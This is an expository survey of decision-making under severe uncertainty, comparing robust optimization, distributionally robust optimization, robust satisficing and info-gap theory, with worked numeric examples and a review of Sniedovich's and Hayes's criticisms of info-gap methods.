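Robust optimization, the older method, is maximin with a fixed bound on the unknown quantities. A planner with past records can put the bound on a probability distribution instead. She gives each record equal weight, which produces an estimated distribution P̂, and assumes that the true distribution P lies within a radius ρ of it. She then chooses the option whose worst expected reward is best:

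max over q of [ min over P with d(P, P̂) ≤ ρ of E_P R(q, u) ]

The distance d is usually the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is pictured as a pile of earth spread along a line, this is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it moves. Suppose the recorded rewards are 8, 10 and 12, each with probability 1/3. Moving the 8 down to 2 shifts a third of the earth by 6, so the new distribution is at distance 2. Lowering all three values by 2 gives the same distance. A ball of radius 2 around the original distribution therefore includes both a distribution with an occasional very bad result and one that is slightly worse throughout.

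Other distances compare the probabilities of each value. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, for example, is infinite if the true distribution includes a value that never occurred in the records. A planner who used it with five records of demand would protect herself only against different mixtures of those five values. Long and colleagues prefer the Wasserstein distance for this reason.

The planner's expected reward is guaranteed to be at least the worst case she calculated only if the true distribution lies inside the ball. A small radius may exclude the true distribution, but a large one makes her plan for distributions that will never occur.

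A 2015 theorem by Fournier and Guillin links the radius to the amount of data. The chance that the true distribution lies outside the ball falls exponentially with the number of records, but the effect of each record shrinks quickly as the number of unknown quantities grows. For the demand at 20 stores, halving a radius already below 1 at the same confidence takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as many records. The theorem also contains constants that are hard to estimate. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, developed guarantees of this kind but advised against using the theoretical radius because it makes decisions too cautious.

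They recommend cross-validation or a similar technique. The planner sets aside some of her records, tries several radii on the rest, and keeps the one that does best on the records she set aside. This is difficult with few records, and it tunes the radius to past conditions. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) proposes a starting value from conformal prediction, which uses a predictor's past errors to build ranges that contain the truth with a chosen frequency. Such a radius protects one chosen quantile of the outcome but does not ensure that the ball contains the true distribution.

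### Satisficing measures

Brown and Sim (2007), in *Satisficing measures for analysis of risky positions*, rated investments by their ability to reach a target. They argued that investors often find it more natural to name a target, such as a fixed sum or the return on a competing fund, than a tolerance for risk.

Their measures mirror existing measures of risk. One common risk measure, conditional value at risk, is the average over the worst part of the possible outcomes, such as the worst 5 per cent. An investor can instead choose a target average and find the smallest worst part that still meets it. Suppose one investment yields 2, 5, 8 or 11 with equal probability, another yields 4, 6, 6 or 8, and her target is 5. The worst three quarters of the first investment's outcomes average 5, but so does the worst half of the second's. The second is therefore better at meeting the target, although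 its overall average is lower, at 6 compared with 6.5.

The average over the worst half is also the lowest possible expected value if each outcome could be up to twice as probable as the investor estimated. The second investment therefore meets the target unless she has underestimated a probability by a factor of more than 2, and the first meets it unless she has underestimated one by a factor of more than 4/3. This is info-gap robustness, with sets of distributions that grow with the factor. Brown and Sim also chose measures that reward diversification and that a computer can optimize over many possible portfolios.

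### Limiting the rate of failure

Long, Sim and Zhou measure something else, which they call fragility. Written for rewards, the fragility of option q at target r is

min { k ≥ 0 : r − E_P R(q, u) ≤ k · d(P, P̂) for every distribution P }

The left side of the inequality is the expected shortfall from the target if P is the true distribution. This shortfall can be at most k times the distance between P and the estimate. If an option has a fragility of 2, its expected reward can miss the target by at most 2 at a distance of 1, and by at most 6 at a distance of 3. The planner chooses the option with the lowest fragility.

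No shortfall is allowed at a distance of zero, so an option that misses the target under the estimated distribution has infinite fragility. An option that meets the target under every distribution has zero fragility. Long and colleagues derive the measure from five properties, including these two. A third is that doubling every shortfall doubles the fragility. Info-gap robustness lacks this property because it depends on where the shortfalls begin, not on how large they become.

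The planner gets a guarantee for every radius ρ without having to choose one. The expected reward can fall more than kρ below the target only if the true distribution lies further than ρ from the estimate, and Fournier and Guillin's theorem bounds the probability of that. Whatever the theorem's unknown constants are, a lower k gives a better guarantee at the same confidence. With many unknowns and few records, though, the theorem's bound is weak, and so is the guarantee.

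Long and colleagues suggest setting the target by finding the best expected result on the records and deciding how much of it to give up. The best prediction for A and B is 10, so a chooser willing to give up 35 per cent of it has a target of 6.5. Someone with enough data can also choose the target by cross-validation. A manager will probably find it easier to say that she would give up a tenth of her predicted profit than to name a Wasserstein radius. But a target chosen in this way controls caution and may have little to do with what she needs. Ben-Haim argued for satisficing on the grounds that people often know what they need, which does not support a target found by cross-validation.

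### A and B at a target of 6.5

With a single estimate instead of a set of records, the model needs no distributions. It requires r − R(q, u) ≤ k · d(u, ũ) for every value u. Let the distance be the horizon h, so that the error weights of 4 and 1 still apply. At a target of 6.5, A's shortfall can be as large as 4h − 3.5 and B's as large as h − 0.5:

| Horizon | A's worst shortfall | B's worst shortfall | A's shortfall per unit of h | B's shortfall per unit of h |
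|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.875 | none | 0.375 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 3.65 | 0.95 |

If the errors have no limit, the last two columns approach 4 and 1, which are the fragilities of A and B. The robust satisficer of operations research therefore picks B. An info-gap analyst picks A, because A first misses the target at a horizon of 0.875 and B at 0.5. She gives no weight to shortfalls beyond those horizons, while the fragility model limits the shortfall at every distance.

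As in the comparison with maximin, the better choice depends on whether every shortfall is equally bad. A chooser who can cover a shortfall by borrowing at a steady price has reason to prefer B, because large errors then cost her about a quarter as much.

With unlimited errors, the target affects fragility only in that the estimate must reach it. B has a fragility of 1 at every target up to 7, and A has 4 at every target up to 10, so the model picks B at targets up to 7 and A above that. This can give strange results. If A's error weight were 1.2, A would have the higher worst reward at every horizon below 15, but the model would still pick B at targets up to 7 because A's fragility would be 1.2.

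Suppose now that neither reward can fall below zero. A's reward reaches zero at a horizon of 10/1.2 ≈ 8.3, where its shortfall per unit of horizon is greatest, so its fragility is 6.5/8.3 ≈ 0.78. B's reward reaches zero at a horizon of 7, so its fragility is 6.5/7 ≈ 0.93, and the model picks A. With A's original weight of 4, A's fragility is 2.6 and the model still picks B. The range of possible outcomes can therefore change the choice, so the planner has to consider extremes even though she sets no radius. If she instead assumes that no error exceeds some horizon, each option's shortfall per unit is greatest at that horizon. The model then picks the same option as maximin with that bound, provided that both options meet the target under the estimate and neither is guaranteed to meet it for every error within the bound.

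The model also has the same problem with the error weights. If the distance measured errors in plain units of reward, A and B would both have a fragility of 1.

### Why the model is solvable

The definition of fragility has a condition for every possible distribution, and there are infinitely many. Long and colleagues replace them with one calculation per record. Imagine an opponent who can change record s to any value u, but has to pay k for each unit of distance. The worst he can do to option q is

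y(s) = min over u of [ R(q, u) + k · d(u, u_s) ]

The option's fragility is the smallest k for which the average of y(s) over the records still meets the target. Distributionally robust optimization has almost the same form, but the planner maximizes the average of y(s) minus kρ. When the rewards are piecewise linear, both problems usually become linear programs, which computers solve quickly even with many variables. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) extends the method beyond linear problems.

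The new model can even be easier to solve than the corresponding robust optimization problem. A driver might want the quickest route through a network of 1,000 roads, each with its own maximum delay d. For a trial value of k, she adds d − k to the normal travel time of every road whose d exceeds k, then finds the shortest route with an ordinary algorithm. If that route meets her target time, she tries a smaller k, and if not, a larger one. If no delay exceeds 10, 20 searches find the smallest workable k to within 0.00001. The robust optimization problem takes 1,001 searches.

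### Tests against distributionally robust optimization

Long and colleagues compared the two methods by simulation. In the first test an investor divided her money among ten stocks, each with a higher average return and more risk than the one before. She wanted the highest average return while keeping her average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases to at most 10 per cent of her capital. The portfolio that was best on 30 records lost an average of 25 per cent in the worst 5 per cent of 10,000 new samples. Both robust methods reduced the risk, and robust satisficing often had the lower risk for the same average return. With 300 records it kept its advantage when the limit was 1 or 5 per cent, but at 10 per cent the two methods did about equally well.

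In this problem the least fragile portfolio is the one whose largest holding is as small as possible. Long and colleagues use a distance that adds up the changes in all the stocks, so the worst case puts the whole change on the largest holding. With the same kind of distance, the least fragile mixture of A and B has 20 per cent of the money in A. Each unit of error in A would then lower the payoff by 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, and each unit in B by 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The mixture therefore has a fragility of 0.8, which is lower than that of B alone, and its estimate of 7.6 is higher than B's.

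When the target is modest, the model divides the money equally among the ten stocks. Equal division works well in practice. In 2009, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal tested 14 more elaborate methods on seven sets of market data, and none consistently beat it. But the distance gives a change of one percentage point in the least volatile stock the same weight as one in the most volatile, although the simulated stocks differed widely in risk. By choosing this distance, the planner has again made a judgement about errors.

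In the second test, a company supplied 20 stores and had only five records of demand. It could order stock in advance at 10 a unit, move it between stores, or place emergency orders at 30. Long and colleagues tried a range of targets and radii and measured the costs on 10,000 new samples. For the same spending on advance stock, robust satisficing had lower costs than distributionally robust optimization on average and in the worst tenth and twentieth of cases. The average costs they plot range from about 4,900 to 5,200, so the savings were at most a few per cent.

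The company's costs were also much less sensitive to the target than to the radius. When Long and colleagues greatly increased the maximum possible demand, the range of good radii changed a lot, but good targets, measured as a percentage of the best cost on the records, stayed almost the same. In this problem, the range of possible outcomes mattered less than it does for A and B. Long and colleagues add that they have not ruled out problems where robust optimization does better.

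### When the two methods coincide

A smaller problem from the same paper shows why the solution is so sensitive to the radius. Each of ten stores may need up to 40 units, though the estimated demand is zero. A unit costs 1 if stocked beforehand and 2 in an emergency. If a robust optimizer sets the radius so that total demand is at most 160, the worst case is four stores needing 40 units each. Stocking one more unit in every store would then cost 10 and save only 8, so she orders nothing. If she raises the limit to 240, six stores may need 40 units each. One more unit in every store then saves 12, so she stocks 40 in each. A robust satisficer with a target cost of 200 orders 20 units for each store.

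The robust optimizer could also have reached that decision, but only if she used a limit of exactly 200 and then happened to choose 20 units per store. At that limit, an extra unit at every store costs 10 and saves 10, so any order from 0 to 40 units per store is equally good for her.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, describe a general result of this kind that Wang and colleagues published in 2025. For convex problems with the Wasserstein distance, each target has a matching radius that leads to the same decision. *From Optimization to Satisficing* (2026) contains a similar theorem for a seller who must set terms without knowing the distribution of what buyers would pay. The two methods match because both trade the average of y(s) against k. If the best attainable average rises with k along a concave curve, every point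 on the curve is best at some radius, just as every admissible choice in Wald's theorem is best under some prior.

If the curve has dents, a robust satisficer can choose options that a robust optimizer would not choose at any horizon. Suppose a third option has an estimate of 7.8 and an error weight of 2. Its worst reward is lower than A's at horizons below 1.1 and lower than B's at horizons above 0.8, so a robust optimizer never picks it. At a target of 7.5, B's estimate is too low, and the third option's fragility of 2 is lower than A's 4, so a robust satisficer picks the third option. Someone who can split her money would do better with 30 per cent in A and 70 per cent in B, which gives an estimate of 7.9 and an error weight of 1.9 even if both errors are at their worst at the same time. *On the KL-Divergence-based Robust Satisficing Model* (2024) describes the same relationship in machine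 learning. The solutions of distributionally robust optimization are a subset of those of robust satisficing, and the two sets are identical when the loss is convex.

For convex problems, therefore, the main advantage of robust satisficing is that a good target may be easier to find than a good radius. Portfolio choice with a limit on risk is a partial exception. Robust optimization enforces the limit for every distribution in the ball, while robust satisficing enforces it only for the recorded data and bounds how fast violations can grow as the distribution moves away from the data.

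### Known and unknown shifts

Li and colleagues study which method does better when the data come from one environment and the decision has to work in another. They prove upper limits on the extra loss that each method can cause. Leaving out terms that are similar for both, the limits are

distributionally robust optimization: L × (distance from the ball to the true distribution) + a penalty that grows with the radius

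robust satisficing: k × (distance from the original distribution to the true one) + the predicted performance given up

Here L is the fastest rate at which any decision's loss can change with the data, and k is never larger than L. The first method shortens the distance used to calculate the limit on the loss, and the second reduces how much the loss can change per unit of distance. Reducing the limit does not prove that the actual loss is lower, so Li and colleagues also ran simulations.

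If the planner knows how large the shift is but not its direction, distributionally robust optimization is better, because she can set the radius to the size of the shift. If she knows the direction but greatly underestimates the size, robust satisficing can be better. In a network of stores where demand had risen, robust satisficing was cheaper when the planner had greatly underestimated the rise and early orders cost little compared with emergency orders. The advantage shrank as early orders became more expensive, and it reversed when she had overestimated the rise. Neither result helps a planner who knows nothing about the shift.

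### Learning and prediction

Many decisions start from a forecast. Sim, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing*, let the planner predict the uncertain quantities from other information, such as the weather or the season. They set the target relative to the result she would expect if she trusted the prediction, and guard against errors in both the prediction and the estimated distribution. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) uses a form like the one for A and B, but limits the actual shortfall, instead of the expected one, in proportion to how far the outcome is from the prediction.

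Machine-learning researchers use the model for systems that have to work on data unlike their training data. *Robust Conic Satisficing* cites tests by Sim and colleagues on well-known data sets, in which robust satisficing generally predicted better than robust optimization when both were cross-validated. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) uses fragility to weight several trained predictors when the mix of cases may change, as when a hospital adopts a diagnostic system trained on data from another hospital where a smaller share of patients were sick. It reports better results than distributionally robust optimization, especially when the mix changes greatly. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns a sequence of actions from rewards, Ruan and colleagues adapted the model in 2023 to Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical description of such problems.

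Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin (2025), in *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks*, compare fragility directly with a rule like info-gap robustness. In their problem a learner repeatedly picks a setting, an adversary shifts it by an unknown amount, and the learner sees a noisy result. One of their algorithms looks for the setting with the lowest fragility. The other looks for the setting that meets the target under the largest shift. They also join the two rules in a single family by requiring that

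R(q, u) ≥ r − (k · h)^p

for every u at a distance h, and choosing the option with the lowest k. When p is 1, k is the fragility. As p grows, small errors may cause less and less shortfall and large errors more and more, and in the limit the rule chooses the option with the greatest info-gap robustness. For A and B with unlimited errors, the target above which the chooser should switch from B to A falls as p rises:

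| p | Switch from B to A above a target of |
|---|---|
| 1 (fragility) | 7 |
| 2 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 6.57 |
| 4 | 6.44 |
| no limit (info-gap) | 6 |

Someone with a target of 6.5 therefore picks B if p is 3 and A if p is 4. The exponent p reflects how much they mind small shortfalls compared with large ones, and Saday and colleagues leave open how a learner should set it.

In the first experiment, some settings could meet the target despite the adversary. The info-gap-like algorithm learned to meet it consistently, and the fragility algorithm met it less reliably. A robust optimizer did worse than both when its radius was half the true size of the shifts or four times it. When the shifts were so large that no setting could always meet the target, every algorithm kept falling short, and the version with p = 2 missed by the least.

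The second experiment used a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, who inject insulin before a meal according to how much carbohydrate they expect to eat. The algorithm chose the dose, and the carbohydrate in the actual meal varied from the announced amount with a standard deviation of about two slices of bread. Both robust satisficing algorithms kept blood sugar closer to the desired range than a robust optimizer with the wrong radius. The robust optimizer did best of all when its radius matched the true variation in the meals, but a clinician is more likely to know what blood sugar level to aim for than how badly patients misjudge their meals.

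## What a wrong estimate does to the analysis

Under severe uncertainty the nominal estimate may be far from the truth, but an info-gap analyst measures every error from it. A planner who minimizes fragility also starts from an estimate, but she limits the shortfall at every distance from it. The info-gap analyst widens the horizon of uncertainty only until an option first misses the requirement, and nothing further out affects her result. Sniedovich (2012), in *Fooled by Local Robustness*, called such a method "utterly unsuitable" for severe uncertainty. Ben-Haim replied in the same issue of *Risk Analysis* with *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult*.

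### Beyond the first failure

In 2007 Sniedovich proved that robustness does not depend on the size of the full space of possibilities, provided that the space extends a little beyond the horizon where the best option first fails. If that option has a robustness of ĥ, it misses the requirement at some possibility just beyond ĥ. The sets are nested, so every larger set also contains that possibility, and the option cannot guarantee the requirement at any larger horizon. For example, when the requirement is 4, B has a robustness of 3 whether the most it could lose is 5 or a million.

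Suppose an engineer is choosing a mount to keep a machine's shaking below some limit. She estimates that the machine will vibrate at 20 hertz, but the estimate is poor and the true frequency could be anywhere from 5 to 100 hertz. A spring mount works at every frequency except a narrow band from 21.2 to 21.8 hertz, where it resonates. A rubber mount works only from 15 to 25 hertz. The spring mount has a robustness of 1.2 hertz and the rubber mount 5 hertz, so a robust satisficer picks the rubber one. Yet the spring mount works over more than 99 per cent of the possible range, and the rubber mount over about a tenth of it.

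The way analysts often calculate robustness in large simulations makes this loss easy to see. *Supporting Fisheries Management by Means of Complex Models* describes the most popular procedure. The analyst starts from the model's reference settings, tries combinations that differ from them more and more, and stops when one gives an unacceptable result. She never simulates the settings beyond that point, a region Sniedovich calls "No Man's Land". He points out that a decision can be fragile near the estimate and sound over most of the space, like the spring mount, or the reverse.

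Ben-Haim can fairly claim the same property as an advantage. Someone who does not know how large the errors could be needs a measure that does not depend on their maximum size, and Sniedovich's theorem shows that robustness is one. But the engineer already knows enough about the mounts to calculate how the spring mount performs at 50 hertz, and robustness does not use that calculation.

The analysis loses nothing in this way for A and B. Once a downward error is large enough to take B's reward below 4, every larger downward error does too, and no upward error does. The objection about distant possibilities therefore matters for options whose performance can recover at errors larger than the smallest one that causes failure.

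### Moving the estimate

The choice between A and B still depends on the analyst's initial estimates. Suppose she needs 4 and estimates B at 5 instead of 7. B's robustness then falls from 3 to 1, below A's 1.5, so she picks A instead of B. The two estimates differ by only 2, even though, starting from 7, she would calculate that B could withstand an error of 3.

She has not contradicted herself. If B's true reward is 5, B still gives her at least the 4 she needs, as its robustness of 3 guaranteed. But the guarantee does not cover how B compares with A. An analyst who estimates B's reward at 7 and one who estimates it at 5 will give opposite advice, even though the first allowed for an error large enough to include the second's estimate.

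If the error weights are fixed, moving the estimate by a distance d, measured in units of the horizon, changes an option's robustness by at most d, because every possibility within h − d of the new estimate is within h of the old one. B's lead over A is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, so B still ranks first as long as each estimate moves by less than 0.75. At that distance A's estimate could be 13 and B's 6.25, which gives both a robustness of 2.25. In examples like this the ranking can withstand at most half as much error as the preferred option can, because the lead is never larger than that option's robustness.

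Sniedovich gives the example of an investor who requires a return of 10 and divides one unit of money between two securities whose estimated returns are equally error-prone. If the estimates are 16 and 14, the most robust choice is to put 60 per cent into the first security, which gives a robustness of 7.2. If they are 20 and 20, the most robust choice is an equal split, with a robustness of 14.1. If they change from 10 and 20 to 20 and 10, the most robust share in the first security rises from 0 to 100 per cent. Sniedovich asks why, under severe uncertainty, an investor should trust the answer for one pair of estimates over the answer for another.

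The harm depends on how far off her estimates are. If she puts 60 per cent into the first security and the better estimates were 20 and 20, her portfolio has a robustness of 13.9, only 2 per cent below the best. If the better estimates were 10 and 20, its robustness is 5.5, when the best portfolio would have 10.

Sniedovich concludes that info-gap theory cannot assume severe uncertainty and also justify giving special attention to the surroundings of an estimate, because if the estimate is good enough to justify that attention, the uncertainty is not severe. In *Second Call for The Reassessment* he lists three assumptions that he finds in Ben-Haim's books: the space of possibilities may be unbounded, the estimate may be no better than a wild guess, and nobody attaches likelihoods to the possibilities. He infers from the last assumption that if the estimate is 0, the truth is no more likely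 to be near 0 than near 2,054 or −167. The risk analyst Mark Burgman objected in 2008 that this definition of severe uncertainty was too narrow to be useful. Sniedovich answered that he had taken the definition from Ben-Haim.

Burgman has a point about practice, since a poor estimate can still be useful. An epidemiologist who expects 10 million deaths in the next influenza pandemic, and admits that she could be wrong by a factor of five, knows much more than someone who picks a number at random. But if she thinks the truth is more likely to be near 10 million than near 10 billion, she has made a rough judgement of likelihood. Sniedovich's dilemma is a problem for an analyst who denies making any such judgement.

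### Ben-Haim's replies

Ben-Haim replies that under every theory of robustness, the analyst starts from models and examines how much error they can contain. He is right, even about Sniedovich's preferred alternatives. A maximin analyst must specify a set of possibilities and a Bayesian a prior distribution, and either can be wrong. But this reply does not answer the complaint about the mounts, where every method would start from the same model of vibration and only the info-gap analyst would ignore most of the model's results.

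His second reply is better. He says that small robustness warrants confidence only near the models, while large robustness warrants it over a wide domain. Sniedovich often describes robustness as a measure of tolerance to small perturbations, but its definition doesn't require them to be small. In the example of the two securities, he calls a circle with a radius of 7.2 exceedingly small compared with the whole plane, but the same is true of any circle, including one that covers every price ever recorded. By that standard, any finite robustness is local.

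Ben-Haim adds that a small robustness is informative because it serves as a warning not to rely on the option. But the warning can be a false alarm, because a small robustness means only that some failure lies near the estimate, not that failures are common. The spring mount's robustness of 1.2 hertz would discourage the engineer from using a mount that works almost everywhere.

He also warns that an analyst who includes every contingency consistent with the laws of science may end up with a uselessly cautious policy. Sniedovich's 2007 paper quotes similar advice from the robust-optimization literature, in which Rustem and Howe recommend choosing scenarios carefully from among "genuinely likely values". Analysts on both sides therefore exclude some possibilities, and they need to justify which ones.

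### Telling large from small

Ben-Haim leaves it to the analyst's judgement whether a robustness is large. This is hard to judge from the number alone, because the horizon is measured relative to the error weights. *Interpreting PPV and NPV of Diagnostic Tests with Uncertain Prevalence*, an info-gap analysis of medical tests, describes the weight as a "contextual judgment of error" and not an upper bound. In its example, an expert estimates the prevalence of a disease at about 0.15 and thinks this may be wrong by 30 per cent or more. Thirty per cent of 0.15 is 0.045, but the printed weight is 0.005, which may be a misprint. With the printed weight, an error of 0.045 counts as a horizon of 9 instead of 1. A clinician who saw only a robustness of 9 could easily think the result was very safe.

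A fractional error is easier to interpret. *Info-gap management of public health Policy for TB* compares ways to control tuberculosis and defines robustness as the greatest fractional error in the model's parameters that still allows an acceptable outcome. Whether a robustness of 0.2 is large depends on the parameter. It probably is for a birth rate taken from a good register, but not for influenza deaths. If the estimate were 10 million deaths, a robustness of 0.2 would cover 8 to 12 million, while the experts consulted in 2004 gave estimates from 2 million to over 50 million. Reaching 50 million would require a robustness of 4.

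She can make this comparison without drawing a probability curve, but she is using the experts' disagreement as evidence of how large a realistic error is. Keith Hayes, a scientist at CSIRO, Australia's national research organization, made the general point in a 2011 report on methods of analysing uncertainty. He wrote that analysts who chose info-gap theory because they were reluctant to specify a probability distribution "may be disappointed to find that they need to specify the plausibility" of the parameter values. Sniedovich quotes the remark on his web page *The CSIRO Report (Keith Hayes, 2011)* and compares the hope of avoiding this requirement to alchemy.

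For A and B, a rough judgement of which errors are believable is enough, but the engineer needs more than that. She should prefer the rubber mount only if she thinks frequencies near 20 hertz are a good deal more believable than those far away. If she thinks 80 hertz is as believable as 18, the spring mount is the better choice, and comparing robustnesses leads her to the wrong one.

### The review by Hayes and colleagues

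Hayes wrote his report for the Australian Centre of Excellence for Risk Analysis, which had helped promote info-gap theory among Australian ecologists. He found that small changes to the initial estimate could change the conclusions. He noted that other methods share this weakness, but considered it important here because info-gap theory does not treat any starting point as more likely than another. If two equally credible experts disagree about the best estimate, the analyst may be unable to identify the best course of action.

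Hayes thought the method's greatest strength was that it makes uncertainty central to the choice between decisions. He wrote that if two robustness curves cross at a low robustness, the analyst learns that current knowledge is not good enough for a reliable decision. But he pointed out that the analyst learns this only by testing different initial estimates, which the method does not require.

Two years later, *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory* (Hayes, Barry and colleagues, 2013) reviewed how ecologists had used the method. It listed four concerns: sensitivity to the initial estimates, the localised nature of the analysis, arbitrary choices in the error model, and the ad hoc use of plausibility. In a passage reproduced in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013), Hayes and colleagues call this use of plausibility "incompatible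 with the theory's core premise" and say that claims resting on it have no logical foundation.

That criticism is too harsh if the analyst states her judgement. Ben-Haim lets her put what she knows about her errors into the shape of the info-gap model, and she could add that she finds large errors less believable than small ones, without assigning a probability to either. Her analysis would then rest on a stated premise, although she could no longer claim that it is free of likelihoods. The criticism does apply to an analyst who denies making such a judgement and then calls a robustness "large".

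Their other main finding was that almost all the ecological applications dealt with uncertainty in a model's parameters, such as the probability of detecting a pest in a trap. They typically ignored doubts about the model's structure and about dependence between its parameters, which can be just as severe. Suppose an ecologist estimates how fast an invasive plant spreads and assumes that the rate is constant. She can calculate how wrong the rate may be before her plan fails. If birds start carrying the seeds to distant islands, the constant-rate model is wrong, and no horizon of uncertainty around the rate includes that possibility. She would be unprepared for it even if her plan's calculated robustness were very high.

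This is a limitation of the applications more than of the theory, because the unknown in an info-gap model can be a whole function. Ben-Haim's lists of possible errors include mistaken equations. But an analyst can build sets only from possibilities she has thought of, which is why Sniedovich objects to claims that the method can cope with "unknown unknowns".

According to the extracts in *Third and Final Call for The Reassessment* (2013), Hayes and colleagues advised ecologists against using info-gap theory as the default under severe uncertainty and asked future users to argue why it should help in their situation. For A and B, the analyst could argue that a larger error never turns a failure into a success, and that both the estimates and the weights are defensible. The engineer could not argue this for her mounts.

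### Starting from several estimates

An analyst who distrusts her estimate can repeat the calculation with other estimates. Suppose one expert estimates B's reward at 7 and another at 5, while both put A's at 10. At a requirement of 4, A's robustness is 1.5 with either expert's estimates, while B's is 3 with the first expert's and 1 with the second's. The method therefore recommends B in the first case and A in the second. Sniedovich asks which recommendation is best, and the method provides no way to decide.

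She could judge each option by its lowest robustness over the experts. B then gets 1 and loses to A. This is maximin applied to the experts, so the most pessimistic expert always sets an option's score. If a third expert put B's reward at 3, B's robustness would be zero, however many others disagreed. She could instead average the two estimates to get 6. B then has a robustness of 2 and wins. But averaging gives the experts equal weight, which is hard to justify if she has no view about which of them is more likely to be right.

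Finding where the recommendation changes is more useful. With A's estimate at 10 and a requirement of 4, B is more robust whenever its estimate is above 5.5. The chooser then only has to decide whether B's estimate should be above or below 5.5. This works well if the experts say 6 and 8, which are both above 5.5, and less well if they say 5 and 7, which fall on either side of it. With many unknowns, the dividing line becomes a surface in many dimensions, which is much harder to interpret.

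### Models with no single centre

Another remedy is to drop contraction, the axiom that the set at horizon zero contains only the nominal estimate. The analyst starts with a range of values she considers equally good estimates and lets the sets grow outward from it. If the range for B is 5 to 7 and the range for A is 8 to 12, the lowest rewards at horizon h are 5 − h for B and 8 − 4h for A. If the required reward is 4, both options have a robustness of 1.

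She now has to choose the ends of a range instead of a point, and only the lower end affects robustness. If she started B's range at 5.5 instead of 5, B would win with a robustness of 1.5. She also no longer has a single predicted outcome. The zeroing theorem now applies to the worst reward in the starting range, so B has zero robustness for a requirement of 5, although most of its range is higher. The wider she makes the ranges, the closer she comes to maximin, and when they include everything she thinks possible, the horizon has no further use.

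Sometimes an analyst can avoid estimating the level of an uncertain quantity. Suppose a buyer has no idea what two suppliers will charge next year but expects their prices to stay close together. Her info-gap model can be the set of all pairs of prices that differ by no more than h. If she is willing to pay up to 2 more by switching supplier, switching has a robustness of 2, however high or low prices are overall. But if she has a fixed budget, the model is useless, because even at h = 0 it includes prices she cannot afford. The model also has an implicit estimate at its centre, which is that the two prices will be equal.

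### Searching the whole space

The most direct answer to Sniedovich is to look beyond the first failure. Robust Decision Making samples the whole space, so it would show that the spring mount works almost everywhere. According to *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, Hall, Lempert and colleagues applied both this method and info-gap theory to greenhouse gas emission paths. They allowed for the possibility that the climate responds abruptly past a threshold. An analyst who works outward from an estimate and stops at the first failure would learn how near such a threshold could be, but not which policies do well beyond it.

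The analyst then has to say how far the space extends. Suppose she decides that A could yield anything from 0 to 20 and B anything from 0 to 10. A meets a requirement of 4 over 80 per cent of its range and B over 60 per cent, so A looks better. If she instead takes every reward within a horizon of 5, A runs from −10 to 30 and B from 2 to 12. A now meets the requirement over 65 per cent of its range and B over 80 per cent. The choice depends on the ends of the ranges instead of the estimate. She also has to weight equal stretches of each range equally, which probabilists regard as a probability judgement.

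A full search can also require a lot of computation. Trying ten values for each of ten parameters takes ten billion runs, so analysts sample instead, and a sample can miss a narrow range of failures. If the engineer tested only whole numbers of hertz, she would miss the band from 21.2 to 21.8.

She can use the search to decide what to measure instead of using it to rank the mounts. If a finer search locates the band, she can ask whether the true frequency lies between 21.2 and 21.8 hertz instead of how far it may be from 20. Running the machine for an hour with a sensor attached might answer that question.

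## When robustness tracks the probability of success

The engineer choosing between two mounts may care less about which tolerates the larger error than about which is more likely to work. Suppose the machine's true frequency follows a bell curve centred on her estimate of 20 hertz, with a standard deviation of 5. The rubber mount, though more robust, then works 68 per cent of the time, and the spring mount 95 per cent. Ben-Haim argues that in many other problems the more robust option is also more likely to succeed, so a robust satisficer can maximize her chance of success without knowing any probabilities. This is his best answer to the probabilists in the problems where it holds.

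### The proxy property

Suppose that the unknown u has a true probability distribution, which the chooser does not know. The chance that option q meets requirement r, which Ben-Haim calls the probability of survival, is

P(q, r) = Prob[ R(q, u) ≥ r ]

Two options q and q′ have the proxy property at that requirement if

ĥ(q, r) > ĥ(q′, r) exactly when P(q, r) > P(q′, r)

The property concerns only the ranking of options, so the chooser learns which option is likelier to succeed but not how likely it is to succeed. Even the best option may have a low chance of success.

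For A and B, suppose that the true rewards follow bell curves centred on the estimates of 10 and 7, with standard deviations equal to the error weights of 4 and 1:

| Requirement | A's robustness | B's robustness | A's chance of success | B's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.933 | 0.999 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| 6.5 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.809 | 0.691 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.599 | 0.023 |
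| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0.401 | 0.00003 |

For requirements up to 9, robustness and probability of success rank the two options the same way, with B ahead below 6 and A ahead above it. Someone who needs 4 and chooses A for its higher estimate fails about 7 times in 100, while someone who chooses B fails about once in 700. At 11 neither option has any robustness, so the method cannot choose between them, although A would succeed two times in five. Ben-Haim's theorems cover only options with some robustness.

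He proves three theorems about when the proxy property holds, all of which rest on two strong assumptions. The uncertainty must reduce to a single number, and the outcome must either only improve or only worsen as that number rises. The info-gap model must also match the true distribution in the right way, although the chooser does not know that distribution.

### Errors of the same shape

The agreement in the table does not depend on bell curves. In his 2020 lecture notes, Ben-Haim gives a short proof for options like A and B. Let v be the true reward of an option, e its estimate and s its error weight. Subtract the estimate from both sides of the condition v ≥ r and divide by the weight:

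Prob(v ≥ r) = Prob[ (v − e)/s ≥ (r − e)/s ]

The fraction (r − e)/s is minus the option's robustness. If the standardized error (v − e)/s has the same distribution for every option, with cumulative probability function G, then

P(q, r) = 1 − G( −ĥ(q, r) )

G never falls as its argument rises, so more robustness never means a lower chance of success. The chooser does not need to know G. The proof is the same whether the standardized errors all follow a uniform distribution or all follow an exponential one.

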